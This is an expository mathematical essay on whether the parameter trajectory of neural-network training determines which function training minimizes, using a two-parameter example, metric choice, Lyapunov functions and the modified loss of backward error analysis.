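# Which function does training minimize? How a parameter trajectory underdetermines its objective

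## Loss, trajectory and objective: the terms of the question

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small network has a few thousand, and a large language model has billions. Training sets their values. A program runs the network on examples, computes one number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and nudges the parameters in a direction that lowers that number. It repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. Practitioners call the number the loss and usually summarize training as minimizing it.

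It is roughly right to say that training minimizes the loss, but the same description fits other functions. Many quantities fall together as the parameters move, and the loss in the program is one of them. The question is whether anything about the process singles out one of these functions as the objective of training, or whether people choose one by convention. Anyone with the code can see which function the program differentiates, but it is open to doubt whether this gives that function any special standing in an account of what the parameters do.

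### How training moves the parameters

The symbol θ denotes the whole list of parameters, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L(θ) assigns a number to every point. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) describes the common setting in which L is a sum over the training examples, and each term measures the disagreement between the network's output and the correct answer, for instance by squaring the difference. To distinguish L from other functions introduced later, we call it the nominal loss, meaning the function whose gradient the training code computes.

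The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when one parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The opposite vector, −∇L(θ), points in the direction of steepest descent, which lowers the loss fastest per unit of distance. Miani notes that this assumes Euclidean, or straight-line, distance in parameter space; a different measure of distance generally gives a different steepest direction.

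Gradient descent is the simplest training algorithm. From the current point θₖ it moves to

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ),

where the small positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on is the trajectory of the run. Most practical methods alter the formula. They estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, or cap its length, or rescale it layer by layer. The term "update rule" covers all of these: it is whatever procedure turns the current parameters, the data, the loss and the step size into the next parameters.

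As the step size shrinks toward zero and the number of steps grows to compensate, the jumps merge into a continuous motion, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

In *Learning Gradient Flow* (2026), k steps of gradient descent with step size η correspond to time t = kη along gradient flow. Along the flow, the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss falls wherever the gradient is not zero. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, because each step moves a finite distance in a straight line while the gradient changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020) note in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that one step departs from the flow by an amount of order η². This error is small for a single step but can accumulate over the many steps of a training run.

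The largest safe step size depends on curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them is the sharpness. On a quadratic bowl with curvature S in some direction, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηS. If S is larger than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and the parameters swing from side to side, further each time. Cohen (2026) starts from this fact in the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* and reports that gradient descent on real neural networks tracks gradient flow early in training, then departs from it once the sharpness reaches about 2/η. Gradient flow therefore describes only some stretches of training accurately.

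### A running example

Two parameters are enough to show most of what matters. Take

L = (x² + 4y²)/2,

a bowl that is four times as curved in the y direction as in the x direction. Its gradient is (x, 4y), and its Hessian has the eigenvalues 1 and 4 everywhere, so the sharpness is 4 and gradient descent is stable for step sizes below 0.5. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −4y, with the solution

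x = x₀e^(−t), y = y₀e^(−4t).

Eliminating t gives the path y = y₀(x/x₀)⁴. The parameters move quickly toward the x axis and then slowly along it to the minimum at the origin.

Gradient descent with step size 0.1 multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.6 at every step. Starting from (1, 1), it takes the following path.

| Steps | x | y | L | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.125 | 1.17 |
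| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.587 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.061 | 0.122 |

Ten steps of size 0.1 correspond to time 1, when gradient flow has reached (0.368, 0.018). Gradient descent agrees fairly well with gradient flow in x, but in y, where the curvature is greater, it is about three times as close to zero.

The last column shows x² + y², the squared distance to the origin. This function appears nowhere in the code, yet it falls at every step. It does so from any starting point except the origin, because each step multiplies x² by 0.81 and y² by 0.36. It also falls along the flow, where it changes at the rate −2x² − 8y².

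### Three meanings of "objective"

Textbook usage does not help much in deciding whether x² + y² is a rival to L. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "objective function" and "loss function" interchangeably for network training. Miani uses "objective function" for the unknown function that the network should learn to imitate, such as the correct labeling of every picture. The varying usage reflects three different ideas.

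In the least demanding sense, an objective is any function that decreases as the process runs. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function, but this report uses the plainer term "descent function". By this standard, x², y² and any sum of the two with positive weights, such as x² + y², qualify just as L does. Under this definition, the same process would have many objectives, so there would be no question of which function is the right one.

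A function generates the motion if steepest descent on it produces the parameters' actual velocity, which is a much harder condition to meet than decreasing along the path. At (1, 1), the flow moves in the direction (−1, −4). Steepest descent on x² + y² would move in the direction (−2, −2), straight toward the origin and about 31 degrees away from the flow's direction. So x² + y² decreases along the path but doesn't generate the motion, at least when distance is Euclidean.

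*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) distinguishes the nominal objective from the one that a practical procedure induces, and works through a case where they differ. Suppose that before each step the program switches off a random part of the model and then computes a gradient for what remains. These steps can be biased relative to the loss of the full model, meaning that even on average they need not follow its negative gradient. They are correct on average for a different function, the loss averaged over all the random ways of switching parts off. Shulgin recommends this averaged function as the more natural description of such a method, concluding from the update rule that the method descends a different function from the one its designers began with.

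The third idea is the purpose of the process. Purpose depends on designers and their reasons, or at least on some role that the function plays, and a record of parameter values contains neither. Turner's forum post *Four usages of loss in AI* distinguishes the loss as a physical computation and as a mathematical object from the loss as something that "represents" a goal, such as writing good novels. Turner would drop the last usage, arguing that a loss is part of the machinery that changes a network and does not by itself encode a goal. One reply to the post defends a modest version of that usage, in which a reward function (the counterpart of a loss in training by trial and error) can fairly be said to represent the designer's intention if it gives reward exactly when the system behaves as the designer wanted. Both positions concern the relation between a function and somebody's aims, and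 the parameters' movement does not determine whether x² + y² meets that standard.

Arguments go wrong when they confuse these ideas. Harris (2020), in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, asked what gradient descent is "truly optimizing for". Harris noticed that the algorithm stops wherever the gradient is zero, at poor minima as well as the best one, and proposed that its true objective was a sum of gradients and the loss only a base objective assigned by a human. In the comments, Harris accepted that the formula had the wrong form and that the true objective was not unique. Using the length of the gradient instead would not fix the proposal. Parameters leaving a saddle point (flat ground that rises in some directions and falls in others) first move onto steeper ground, which increases the gradient's length, so that length is not in general a descent function. The fact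 that a process stops where some quantity is zero is weak evidence that it minimizes that quantity and no evidence about its purpose.

A related warning applies to trained systems, as opposed to training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines a system's behavioral objective as the one that a perfect method of inferring goals from behavior would recover, and concedes that arguably any system has one, "including bricks and bottle caps". Being able to attribute such an objective to a system therefore does little to explain the system.

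### Underdetermination and the levels of evidence

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a belief when it is not enough to settle whether to hold that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a shopping bill. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. In this report, the evidence is the motion of the parameters, and the possible answers are the functions that training might be minimizing.

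How many candidates survive depends on how much of the motion one has seen, and four levels of evidence are worth keeping apart.

Even a complete and exact record of a single run's trajectory, including its timing, is consistent with infinitely many functions that could generate the motion. In the running example, the flow from (1, 1) follows the curve y = x⁴. Adding (y − x⁴)² to L changes its value only off this curve, at points the run never reaches. The added term's gradient is also zero on the curve, so steepest descent on the new function carries the parameters from (1, 1) along the same curve at the same speed.

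The whole flow, which is the set of paths the parameters take from every starting point, provides more evidence than a single trajectory. It rules out the function just built, which sends the parameters along different paths when they start off the curve. Under Euclidean distance, the flow determines the function up to a constant, because two functions that generate the same flow have the same gradient everywhere. This result depends on the choice of distance, however. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that a wide class of rules that lower a function can be rewritten as steepest descent on it under some suitable measure of distance.

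The curve also depends on the step size. In the running example, the points fall on y = x^4.85 with step 0.1 and on y = x^4.35 with step 0.05, and the exponent approaches 4 as the step size goes to zero. A function whose gradient flow follows one of these curves will not match the others unless the function itself changes with the step size.

The richest evidence comes from applying the update rule to many losses, which shows how the motion changes when someone edits the function in the code. If 4y² in L is replaced by 9y², then at a step size of 0.1 the multiplier for y drops from 0.6 to 0.1, while x behaves as before. Anyone who takes x² + y² to be the objective must explain why editing a different function changed the motion.

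Anyone who claims that training underdetermines its objective has to say at which of these levels, because the claim can be true at one and false at the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan made the same complaint about debates over science, where people defend a weak form of underdetermination and then draw conclusions that only a strong form would support. The encyclopedia also separates transient underdetermination, which further evidence could remove, from the permanent kind. Both occur here. Starting the run from a different point can reveal the extra term (y − x⁴)², but adding 7 to the loss changes no gradient, so it doesn't affect the parameters at any level.

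A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is wrong. The encyclopedia traces this problem to the physicist Pierre Duhem. For example, the hypothesis that training descends F does not predict how the parameters will move until someone specifies a measure of distance, a step size and an update rule. If the prediction fails, one can always keep F and revise one of these instead.

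The purpose of a real system can be unclear in the same way. The opening post of the forum thread *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* lists several possible purposes for OpenAI's language model GPT-3: to predict the next word, or to predict it assuming that the text is typical of the internet in 2019, that it is a weighted random sample from the training set, or that it is such a sample from only the parts of the set that the program actually used. These descriptions differ in what they imply for text outside the training set. One reply says that for such text there is no fact about which training signal the model received, only about which signal it would have received. Another says that the thread's question is the wrong one to ask.

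Four views deserve to be stated in their strongest form. Few authors have argued for them as answers to this exact question, and much of their support comes from numerical analysis, neuroscience, the philosophy of physics and the inference of rewards from behavior.

- View one: the objective is the function that best predicts the path, which may turn out to be a modified loss, the nominal loss plus terms that depend on the step size, and *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) already speaks of gradient descent as minimizing such a function.
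- View two: the objective is the function that training would follow if someone changed the conditions of the run.
- View three: no single function is the objective, because only a class of equivalent losses is real and the choice of one member is a convention.
- View four: a process can minimize a function without having it as an objective, since an objective requires something more than descent.

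## How the same training flow descends many functions

In the running example, steepest descent on x² + y² fails to generate the flow only because distance is Euclidean. Under a different measure of distance, steepest descent on x² + y² reproduces the motion exactly, and much the same is true of any other function that decreases along the flow. This result needs only elementary mathematics, and proponents of all four views can accept it, but they disagree about what follows from it.

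### Trading the function against the metric

A metric defines the length of a small change in the parameters. It assigns a symmetric matrix M to each point, and the squared length of a small displacement u is uᵀMu. M must be positive definite, meaning that uᵀMu is positive for every nonzero u. The identity matrix gives Euclidean distance. Under the diagonal matrix diag(1, 1/4), a move of 2 in y has the same length as a move of 1 in x.

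If M measures the length, steepest descent on a function F is the motion

dθ/dt = −M⁻¹∇F.

A function alone therefore does not determine a flow. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) raise this as an objection to theories that posit a cost function and then predict that neurons or synapses descend it. For example, two models of how a neuron adjusts its response to input, from 2007 and 2013, use the same cost function but predict different dynamics. The predictions differ because the 2007 model uses Euclidean distance and the 2013 model uses the Fisher information metric, which measures how far apart the probability distributions described by the parameters are.

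Niu (2026), in *Continuous-Time Dynamics of the Difference-of-Convex Algorithm*, finds the same dependence in a method that writes its objective as one convex (bowl-shaped) function minus another. In the limit of small steps, a damped version of the method is steepest descent on the objective, with the Hessian of the first convex function as the metric, so two ways of splitting the same objective can lead to different paths. The simplest split of the running example is L minus zero, which makes the metric diag(1, 4) and sends the parameters straight to the origin. Euclidean steepest descent on (x² + y²)/2 gives the same flow.

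One can also keep the flow fixed and change both the function and the metric. With a suitable metric, each function in the table generates the original flow, dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −4y.

| Function | Metric |
|---|---|
| L = (x² + 4y²)/2 | diag(1, 1) |
| (x² + y²)/2 | diag(1, 1/4) |
| (x² + 16y²)/2 | diag(1, 4) |

The last function is half the squared length of ∇L. It can increase along the training flow near a saddle point, but on this bowl it decreases, as L does.

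Let g be the nonzero velocity of the parameters at some point, and let p = −∇F be the downhill vector of a candidate function F. The candidate generates the motion there if Mg = p for some positive definite metric M. Then p·g = gᵀMg > 0. Since p·g is the rate at which F falls, a function that is not falling at that point cannot generate the motion under any metric.

Falling is also sufficient. Shoji and colleagues write the metric out explicitly for a system with D parameters:

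M = ppᵀ/(p·g) + u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_(D−1)u_(D−1)ᵀ,

where the vectors u₁ to u_(D−1) span the directions perpendicular to g. The first term sends g to p, and the other terms send g to zero, so Mg = p. To see that M is positive definite, take any displacement w. Then wᵀMw is a sum of squares, and it vanishes only if w is perpendicular to p and to every u. Being perpendicular to every u forces w to be parallel to g, and no nonzero multiple of g is perpendicular to p when p·g is positive. They also prove the converse, that every metric with Mg = p has this form for some choice of the u vectors.

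The condition Mg = p leaves D(D − 1)/2 entries of M free at each point, or 499,500 for a network with a thousand parameters. With two parameters, one entry is free. For example, at the point (1, 1), the flow is g = (−1, −4), and the candidate (x² + y²)/2 has p = (−1, −1). The matrix with rows (1 − 4b, b) and (b, (1 − b)/4) satisfies Mg = p for every number b, and it is positive definite whenever b is below 0.2.

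Fixing the metric first removes this freedom. The test, which Surace and colleagues describe in an appendix, is to apply the metric to the flow and check whether the result is the gradient of some function. If it is, the function is unique up to an added constant, at least around a single stable rest point. If it isn't, no function generates the flow under that metric. For example, using the matrix above with b = 0.1 everywhere, not just at (1, 1), would require the gradient (0.6x + 0.4y, 0.1x + 0.9y). No function has this gradient, because its cross-derivatives, 0.4 and 0.1, differ. Naming a metric in advance therefore makes a claim about the flow that could be false, whereas a metric can always be fitted afterwards to a falling function at points where the parameters are moving.

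### How much distortion a candidate needs

Some candidates need a much stranger metric than others. The condition number of M, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, gives a rough measure of the strangeness. It equals 1 for Euclidean distance and grows as the metric stretches some directions relative to others. If ψ is the angle between g and p, Shoji and colleagues prove that the smallest condition number available at a point is

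(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|),

and that the following metric achieves it:

M = ppᵀ/(p·g) + (p·p)/(p·g) × (I − ggᵀ/(g·g)).

For (x² + y²)/2 at (1, 1), the angle is about 31 degrees and the minimum condition number is about 3.1. The matrix in the family above with b ≈ 0.106 attains this minimum. The simpler metric diag(1, 1/4) comes close, with a condition number of 4.

The minimum condition number rises to about 14 at 60 degrees and 13,000 at 89 degrees, and at 90 degrees no metric exists. In a large network's parameter space, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D. Near a right angle, the minimum is close to 4/cos²ψ. For a network with a million parameters, a function unrelated to the loss is as likely to be rising as falling at a given point, and if it is falling, it typically needs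 a condition number in the millions. Many functions besides the loss therefore qualify, but most of them require a metric that distorts distance extremely. The condition number measures departure from Euclidean distance, so a large one counts against a function only if there is some reason to treat Euclidean distance as the standard.

Shoji and colleagues apply their construction to feedback alignment, a training rule proposed as more plausible for brains than the standard one. Standard training computes the gradient by sending error signals backward through the same weights that carried the input forward. Feedback alignment sends them back through fixed random weights, so the update generally differs from the negative gradient. The team trained a small linear network this way to classify handwritten digits and computed the least distorted metric connecting the update to the true gradient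 during training. The loss fell overall, though not at every step.

The paper calculates each metric in this example from the update and the gradient at that moment, so the metric was certain to fit as long as the two vectors met at an acute angle. It doesn't predict the next update. The paper presents its results as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning, but the same algebra would turn feedback alignment into steepest descent on any other function that decreased throughout the run, including functions unrelated to digits.

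A finite step along steepest descent can raise the function. With step size 0.6 in the running example, each step multiplies x by 0.4 and y by −1.4. Every step points along steepest descent on (x² + y²)/2 under diag(1, 1/4), but the first step from (1, 1) raises that function from 1 to 1.06. Shoji and colleagues show that, for a rule that lowers a function at every step, a suitable metric exists if the step size is small enough. Their bound on the step size is tighter where the function curves downward more strongly, and no bound is needed for a convex function.

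### Losses that sometimes rise

Real training losses rise as well as fall, so Shoji and colleagues count a learning rule as effective if the loss is lower at the end of a window of time m than at the start. They then replace the loss with its average over the coming window. That average changes at the rate (L(t + m) − L(t))/m, which is negative by assumption. On that basis, they assume "without loss of generality" that the loss itself never rises.

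This step is doubtful because the average is a function of time along a run, whereas steepest descent requires a function of the parameters. If the flow is deterministic and does not change over time, one can fix this by assigning to each point θ the average loss over the first m units of the run that starts at θ. But this new function depends on the update rule as well as the loss.

In the running example, the candidate F = (x² + y²)/2 + 0.9xy is a bowl with its minimum at the origin, but at (2, −1) it rises along the flow at a rate of 1. It still meets their definition, because over any window of 3 time units it ends lower than it began from every starting point except the origin. Averaging F over the next 3 units gives a function almost exactly proportional to 4x² + 2.88xy + y². F weights x² and y² equally, but the average gives x² four times the weight of y² because y decays four times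 as fast. Away from the origin, the flow is steepest descent on the averaged function under some metric, but at (2, −1) no metric makes it steepest descent on F.

The repair also fails if future losses depend on more than the current parameters, as they do when training draws random batches or changes its step size on a schedule. Shoji and colleagues can add time or velocity as variables, and they handle random update rules by averaging over the possible updates. These changes are reasonable, but each one alters what the function depends on. A loss that falls only on average is therefore weaker evidence that training descends it than a loss that falls throughout training.

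### What goes wrong at the minimum

So far the metric has been a matrix chosen at one point. Treating a whole flow as steepest descent requires matrices that vary continuously from point to point. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved that such matrices exist wherever the flow is moving, provided the flow has a strict Lyapunov function, which is a descent function that decreases at every point where the flow is not at rest. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, had earlier written such flows as a matrix times the gradient of the descent function, but their matrix need not be symmetric, so it does not always correspond to a metric.

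The exclusion of rest points is a real limitation. Consider the candidates

F = (x² + y²)/2 + cxy.

Along the flow of the running example, F changes at the rate −x² − 5cxy − 4y², which is negative everywhere except the origin when |c| < 0.8. For these values of c, there is a continuous metric M that makes the flow steepest descent on F everywhere except the origin. On the x axis, the flow is (−x, 0) and the gradient of F is (x, cx), so the off-diagonal entry of M must equal c. On the y axis, the flow is (0, −4y) and the gradient is (cy, y), so the same entry must equal c/4. Both requirements hold arbitrarily close to the origin, so unless c is zero, the entry has no limit there and M can't be extended continuously to the minimum at the origin.

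Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* gives the general rule. Suppose the flow near a rest point w is approximately −A(θ − w) for an invertible matrix A, and let H be the Hessian of the candidate function at w. Any continuous metric must equal HA⁻¹ at w, so no such metric exists unless HA⁻¹ is symmetric and positive definite. For (x² + y²)/2 in the running example, the metric at the origin must be diag(1, 1/4). The least distorted metrics found separately at each point, such as the one with condition number 3.1 at (1, 1), do not converge to this matrix near the origin, so they do not form a metric that is continuous there.

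*Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) establishes when a flow is the gradient flow of a given function under a smooth metric on the whole space. It follows a bachelor's thesis, *Transformations of ODEs into gradient systems in stationary points* (Bílý, 2014), on extending such a metric continuously to a rest point. The result covers functions whose only critical point is the minimum, where the Hessian H has no zero eigenvalues. If −A is the flow's linearization at the minimum, then under mild smoothness conditions the metric exists if and only if the flow rests at the minimum, the function decreases along the flow everywhere else, and HA is symmetric and positive definite. In the running example, symmetry forces H to be diagonal. The flow therefore fixes the axes of an acceptable candidate's curvature at the minimum but leaves the amount along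 each axis free. With D parameters that decay at D different rates, a candidate's Hessian has D free numbers instead of D(D + 1)/2.

Brooks and Maas discuss one case where symmetry has a physical meaning, the Markov chain, which is a system that hops at random between states at fixed rates. Its relative entropy, a measure of how far the current probabilities are from their long-run values, decreases over time. Earlier work they cite shows that the probabilities follow steepest descent on relative entropy exactly when the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run traffic from any state to any other equals the traffic back. If probability circulates around a loop in one direction, relative entropy still falls, but no metric on the whole space makes the motion steepest descent.

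A candidate function can also be too flat. Surace and colleagues give the example of the flow dx/dt = −x and the function x⁴, which decreases along the flow everywhere except at zero. For the flow to be steepest descent on x⁴, the metric would have to be 4x². This is positive away from zero, but at zero it gives every displacement a length of zero, which a metric cannot do.

A more serious obstacle affects flows that spiral into a rest point. Bárta proves that they admit no metric there for any twice-differentiable descent function. Steepest descent near a rest point has the matrix M⁻¹H, and the product of a positive definite matrix and a symmetric one has only real eigenvalues, whereas a spiral requires complex ones. One of his examples, up to the sign of a coordinate, is

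dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −2x − 2v.

In the continuous form of gradient descent with momentum on the loss x², the state consists of the parameter x and its velocity v. For small positive ε, the function 2x² + v² + εxv decreases along this flow, so the flow is steepest descent on that function everywhere except at the origin, where it is at rest. Shoji and colleagues propose to account for momentum by adding velocity to the state, which works only if the origin is excluded.

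How much these failures matter is debatable. Gradient flow approaches a nondegenerate minimum without reaching it in finite time, so a defender of the candidate with the xy term could exclude the origin. The metric would then take different values along different paths toward the point that training approaches. The results also apply less directly to large networks, whose minima often form connected flat regions where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Brooks and Maas's theorem excludes such points, and Bárta shows that the existence of a metric there can depend on which descent function one picks.

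### Rivals with independent uses

The alternatives so far may look like mathematical curiosities, built only to compete with L. Mangesius and Delvenne (2014), in *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems*, study a flow whose rival functions all have uses of their own. In a consensus system, each node of a network holds a number and moves it toward the numbers of its neighbors:

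dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The connection strengths wᵢⱼ are the same in both directions, so the total stays constant and every node ends at the average, a. Write ρᵢ = xᵢ/a. Mangesius and Delvenne prove that the sum of H(ρᵢ) over all nodes falls along the flow exactly when H is strictly convex. For every such H with a suitable second derivative, they then construct a metric under which the flow is steepest descent on the sum. For two connected nodes, the corresponding entry of M⁻¹ is proportional to

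−wᵢⱼ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)/(h(ρᵢ) − h(ρⱼ)),

where h is the derivative of H. The entry is zero for any two nodes without a connection, so each metric respects the structure of the network.

If the numbers are voltages on capacitors joined by resistors, taking H to be a square gives the electrical energy that the circuit loses as heat. If they are the probabilities of finding a random walker at each node, H(ρ) = ρ log ρ gives the relative entropy. A third function, the weighted sum of squared differences between connected nodes, generates the same flow under Euclidean distance. So engineers and probability theorists can give different answers about what this equation minimizes, each with a sensible metric.

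However, if one keeps the metric that belongs to the electrical energy but replaces the energy with the relative entropy, the result is a different, nonlinear flow. The equation of motion constrains the combination of function and metric, not either one alone.

This example is the best evidence that the same flow can descend several natural functions, not just contrived ones. It doesn't show that this is also true of neural network training. All these functions meet the symmetry condition at the end point because the consensus flow is linear and symmetric, and a training flow is usually neither over long distances.

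### What every candidate shares

If two functions generate the same whole flow, each under its own continuous metric, they have the same critical points, because −∇F = Mg is zero exactly where g is zero. At critical points where the Hessians have no zero eigenvalues, the number of directions in which each function curves downward equals the number of directions in which the flow moves away, so a minimum of one function is also a minimum of the other, and likewise for saddles.

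Absil and Kurdyka (2006) prove in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* that the local minima of a real analytic function (one that equals its power series near every point) are exactly the stable rest points of its gradient flow. If a function has derivatives of every order but is not analytic, a local minimum can be unstable, and a stable point need not be a local minimum.

The candidate functions can differ in almost every other respect, including which minimum is lowest. For example, the one-parameter flow dx/dt = x − x³ has stable rest points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. Under Euclidean distance, it descends x⁴/4 − x²/2, whose minima are both 0.25 below its value at 0. Under the metric eˣ, it descends a function whose minimum at 1 is about 0.44 below its value at 0, while its minimum at −1 is only about 0.15 below. Even observing the parameters' motion from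 every possible starting point would therefore show where training can end, but not whether it ended at the lower minimum.

Functions that decrease along the same flow can also do so at different rates. In the running example, ln|x| falls at a rate of exactly 1 wherever x is not zero, even where the loss has nearly leveled off. Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative*, prove more generally that for any smooth negative rate chosen on a closed and bounded region away from the recurrent parts of a flow, there is a descent function that falls at that rate there. The shape of a falling curve therefore does not identify the function that produced it.

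Many flows besides training also have a descent function. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every flow on a compact space splits into a chain-recurrent set and a remainder on which a single function falls strictly along the flow. The chain-recurrent set consists of the points to which the flow returns if it receives arbitrarily small nudges at long intervals. It includes all rest points and cycles, on which no function can keep falling. Later work extended the result to noncompact spaces and to smooth functions. Combined with the theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, it implies that any smooth flow is steepest descent on some function outside its chain-recurrent set. This applies to a pendulum slowing down through friction as well as to a network in training. The statement that training descends some function therefore means only that training does not recur.

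### A single path

A single run constrains the function far less than the whole flow does, even under Euclidean distance, as the extra term (y − x⁴)² showed. A finite list of gradient descent steps constrains it even less. Any finite sequence of distinct points is a possible run on some smooth function, because the steps specify the gradient only at finitely many points.

Requiring the function to be convex narrows the choice less than one might expect. A curve is self-contracted if a point moving along it never gets farther from any point still ahead on the curve. Every path of Euclidean gradient flow on a convex function is self-contracted. *Self-contracted curves are gradient flows of convex functions* (2018) proves a converse, that any curve meeting a somewhat stronger version of the condition is a gradient-flow path of some convex function. Some logarithmic spirals meet this stronger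 condition, so a single run that winds endlessly around its end point can be Euclidean steepest descent on a convex function. However, if a linear flow consists entirely of such spirals, no metric defined at its center can make it steepest descent on a twice-differentiable function.

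## View one: the objective is the function that best predicts the path

A function qualifies as the objective too easily if we can choose its metric after seeing the path. Under view one, we therefore keep the metric Euclidean and compare where gradient flow on each candidate would carry the parameters with where they actually went. If two functions both decrease along the path, the one whose flow stays closer to the actual steps has the better claim to be the objective, just as we prefer the more accurate of two theories of planetary motion. The nominal loss is also a hypothesis about the path, even though it appears in the code, and its predictions are slightly wrong at any finite step size.

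This view draws on numerical analysis and on machine learning papers that describe gradient descent as "implicitly minimizing" a function other than the loss. It concludes that this other function is the objective, a claim most of those papers do not make.

### Deriving the modified loss

Euler's method approximately solves an equation dθ/dt = f(θ) by repeatedly evaluating f at the current point and moving in a straight line for a time η. With f = −∇L, this is gradient descent with step size η. Backward error analysis looks for a slightly different equation that the computed points solve, whereas the usual analysis measures how far those points are from the true solution of the original equation. Barrett and Dherin trace the idea to James Wilkinson's 1960 work on linear algebra, in which he treated a computed answer as the exact answer to a problem with altered data.

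Suppose that the altered equation is dθ/dt = f(θ) + ηf₁(θ), where f₁ is unknown. A Taylor expansion gives its solution after a time η:

θ(η) = θ + ηθ′ + (η²/2)θ″ + terms of order η³.

The first derivative θ′ is f + ηf₁. By the chain rule, the second derivative θ″ is f′f plus smaller terms, where f′ is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Collecting powers of η,

θ(η) = θ + ηf + η²(f₁ + ½f′f) + terms of order η³.

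A gradient descent step is θ + ηf, with no η² term, so the two agree to this order only if f₁ = −½f′f. For f = −∇L, the matrix f′ is −H, where H is the Hessian of L. The correction is then

f₁ = −½H∇L = −¼∇‖∇L‖²,

because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L. The correction is itself the gradient of a function, which can be added to the loss:

dθ/dt = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²).

The function in brackets is the modified loss. Its flow differs from a single gradient descent step by order η³, compared with η² for the flow of L.

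In the running example, ‖∇L‖² is x² + 16y², so at step size 0.1 the modified loss is 0.525x² + 2.4y². Its flow shrinks y at a rate of 4.8 instead of 4. The table shows the factor by which y changes in one step.

| Step size | Gradient descent | Flow on L | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| 0.05 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |

Halving the step size divides the error of the nominal flow by about 3.8 and that of the modified flow by about 7.5, close to the factors of 4 and 8 expected from their orders. After ten steps of size 0.1 from (1, 1), gradient descent gives y = 0.0060, compared with 0.0082 for the modified flow and 0.0183 for the nominal flow.

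The extra term penalizes large gradients. It does not move the minimum of this bowl, and Barrett and Dherin show more generally that local minima of L remain local minima of the modified loss. The term matters more where the minima form a curve, because the path then determines which minimum the parameters reach.

Barrett and Dherin illustrated this in 2020 with a model that multiplies an input u by two parameters, a and b, and should output v. The loss is L = (v − abu)²/2, and its minima lie along the hyperbola ab = v/u. They found that gradient descent with small steps followed the flow of L to the hyperbola. With larger steps it took a longer path to a different point, where a² + b² was smaller, and it stayed closer to the flow of the modified loss, which here is

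L × (1 + (η/2)u²(a² + b²)).

The flow of L keeps a² − b² constant. Each gradient descent step multiplies this quantity by exactly 1 − 2η²u²L, and the modified flow shrinks it by the same factor to leading order. The modified flow therefore predicts the decay, while the flow of L does not. Experiments on larger networks gave only indirect support for the modified flow. Handwritten-digit classifiers trained with larger steps had smaller gradients at the point of best test accuracy.

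The comparisons so far are all between gradient flows. Gradient steps of size η on L reproduce the path exactly, because that is how the program computed it. A defender of view one therefore has to explain why flow is the right standard. One answer is that a description in steps leaves part of the behavior in the step size, while a description by flow puts it into the function, where we can examine it. In the two-parameter model, for example, it is obvious from the modified loss, but not from L, why large steps lead to a flatter minimum. This answer seems reasonable to us, but it depends on what makes a good explanation, which accuracy alone does not settle.

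### What "implicitly minimizes" means

Papers differ in how strongly they state this result. Barrett and Dherin conclude that gradient descent "effectively optimizes a modified loss". Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, write that it "can thus be seen as implicitly minimising" that loss. *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (2026) states that one step "maps to the exact flow of a modified loss", which is true only if one keeps the higher-order terms that the formula abbreviates. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that finite steps follow "a nearby dynamics".

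The theorem supports the cautious wording, since it bounds the distance between two paths over one step. The program never evaluates the modified loss, and the theorem holds whether or not anyone wanted that loss to be small. These papers claim that the modified loss approximately generates the motion, not that it is the purpose of training.

Even that claim has a gap, which Rosca and Deisenroth identify. Matching one step fixes the correction f₁ only at the point where the step begins, so f₁ can take other values elsewhere. For instance, one can freeze one of its factors at the starting point θₖ and use −½H(θ)∇L(θₖ). The result is gradient flow on a different function,

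L(θ) + (η/2)∇L(θ)·∇L(θₖ),

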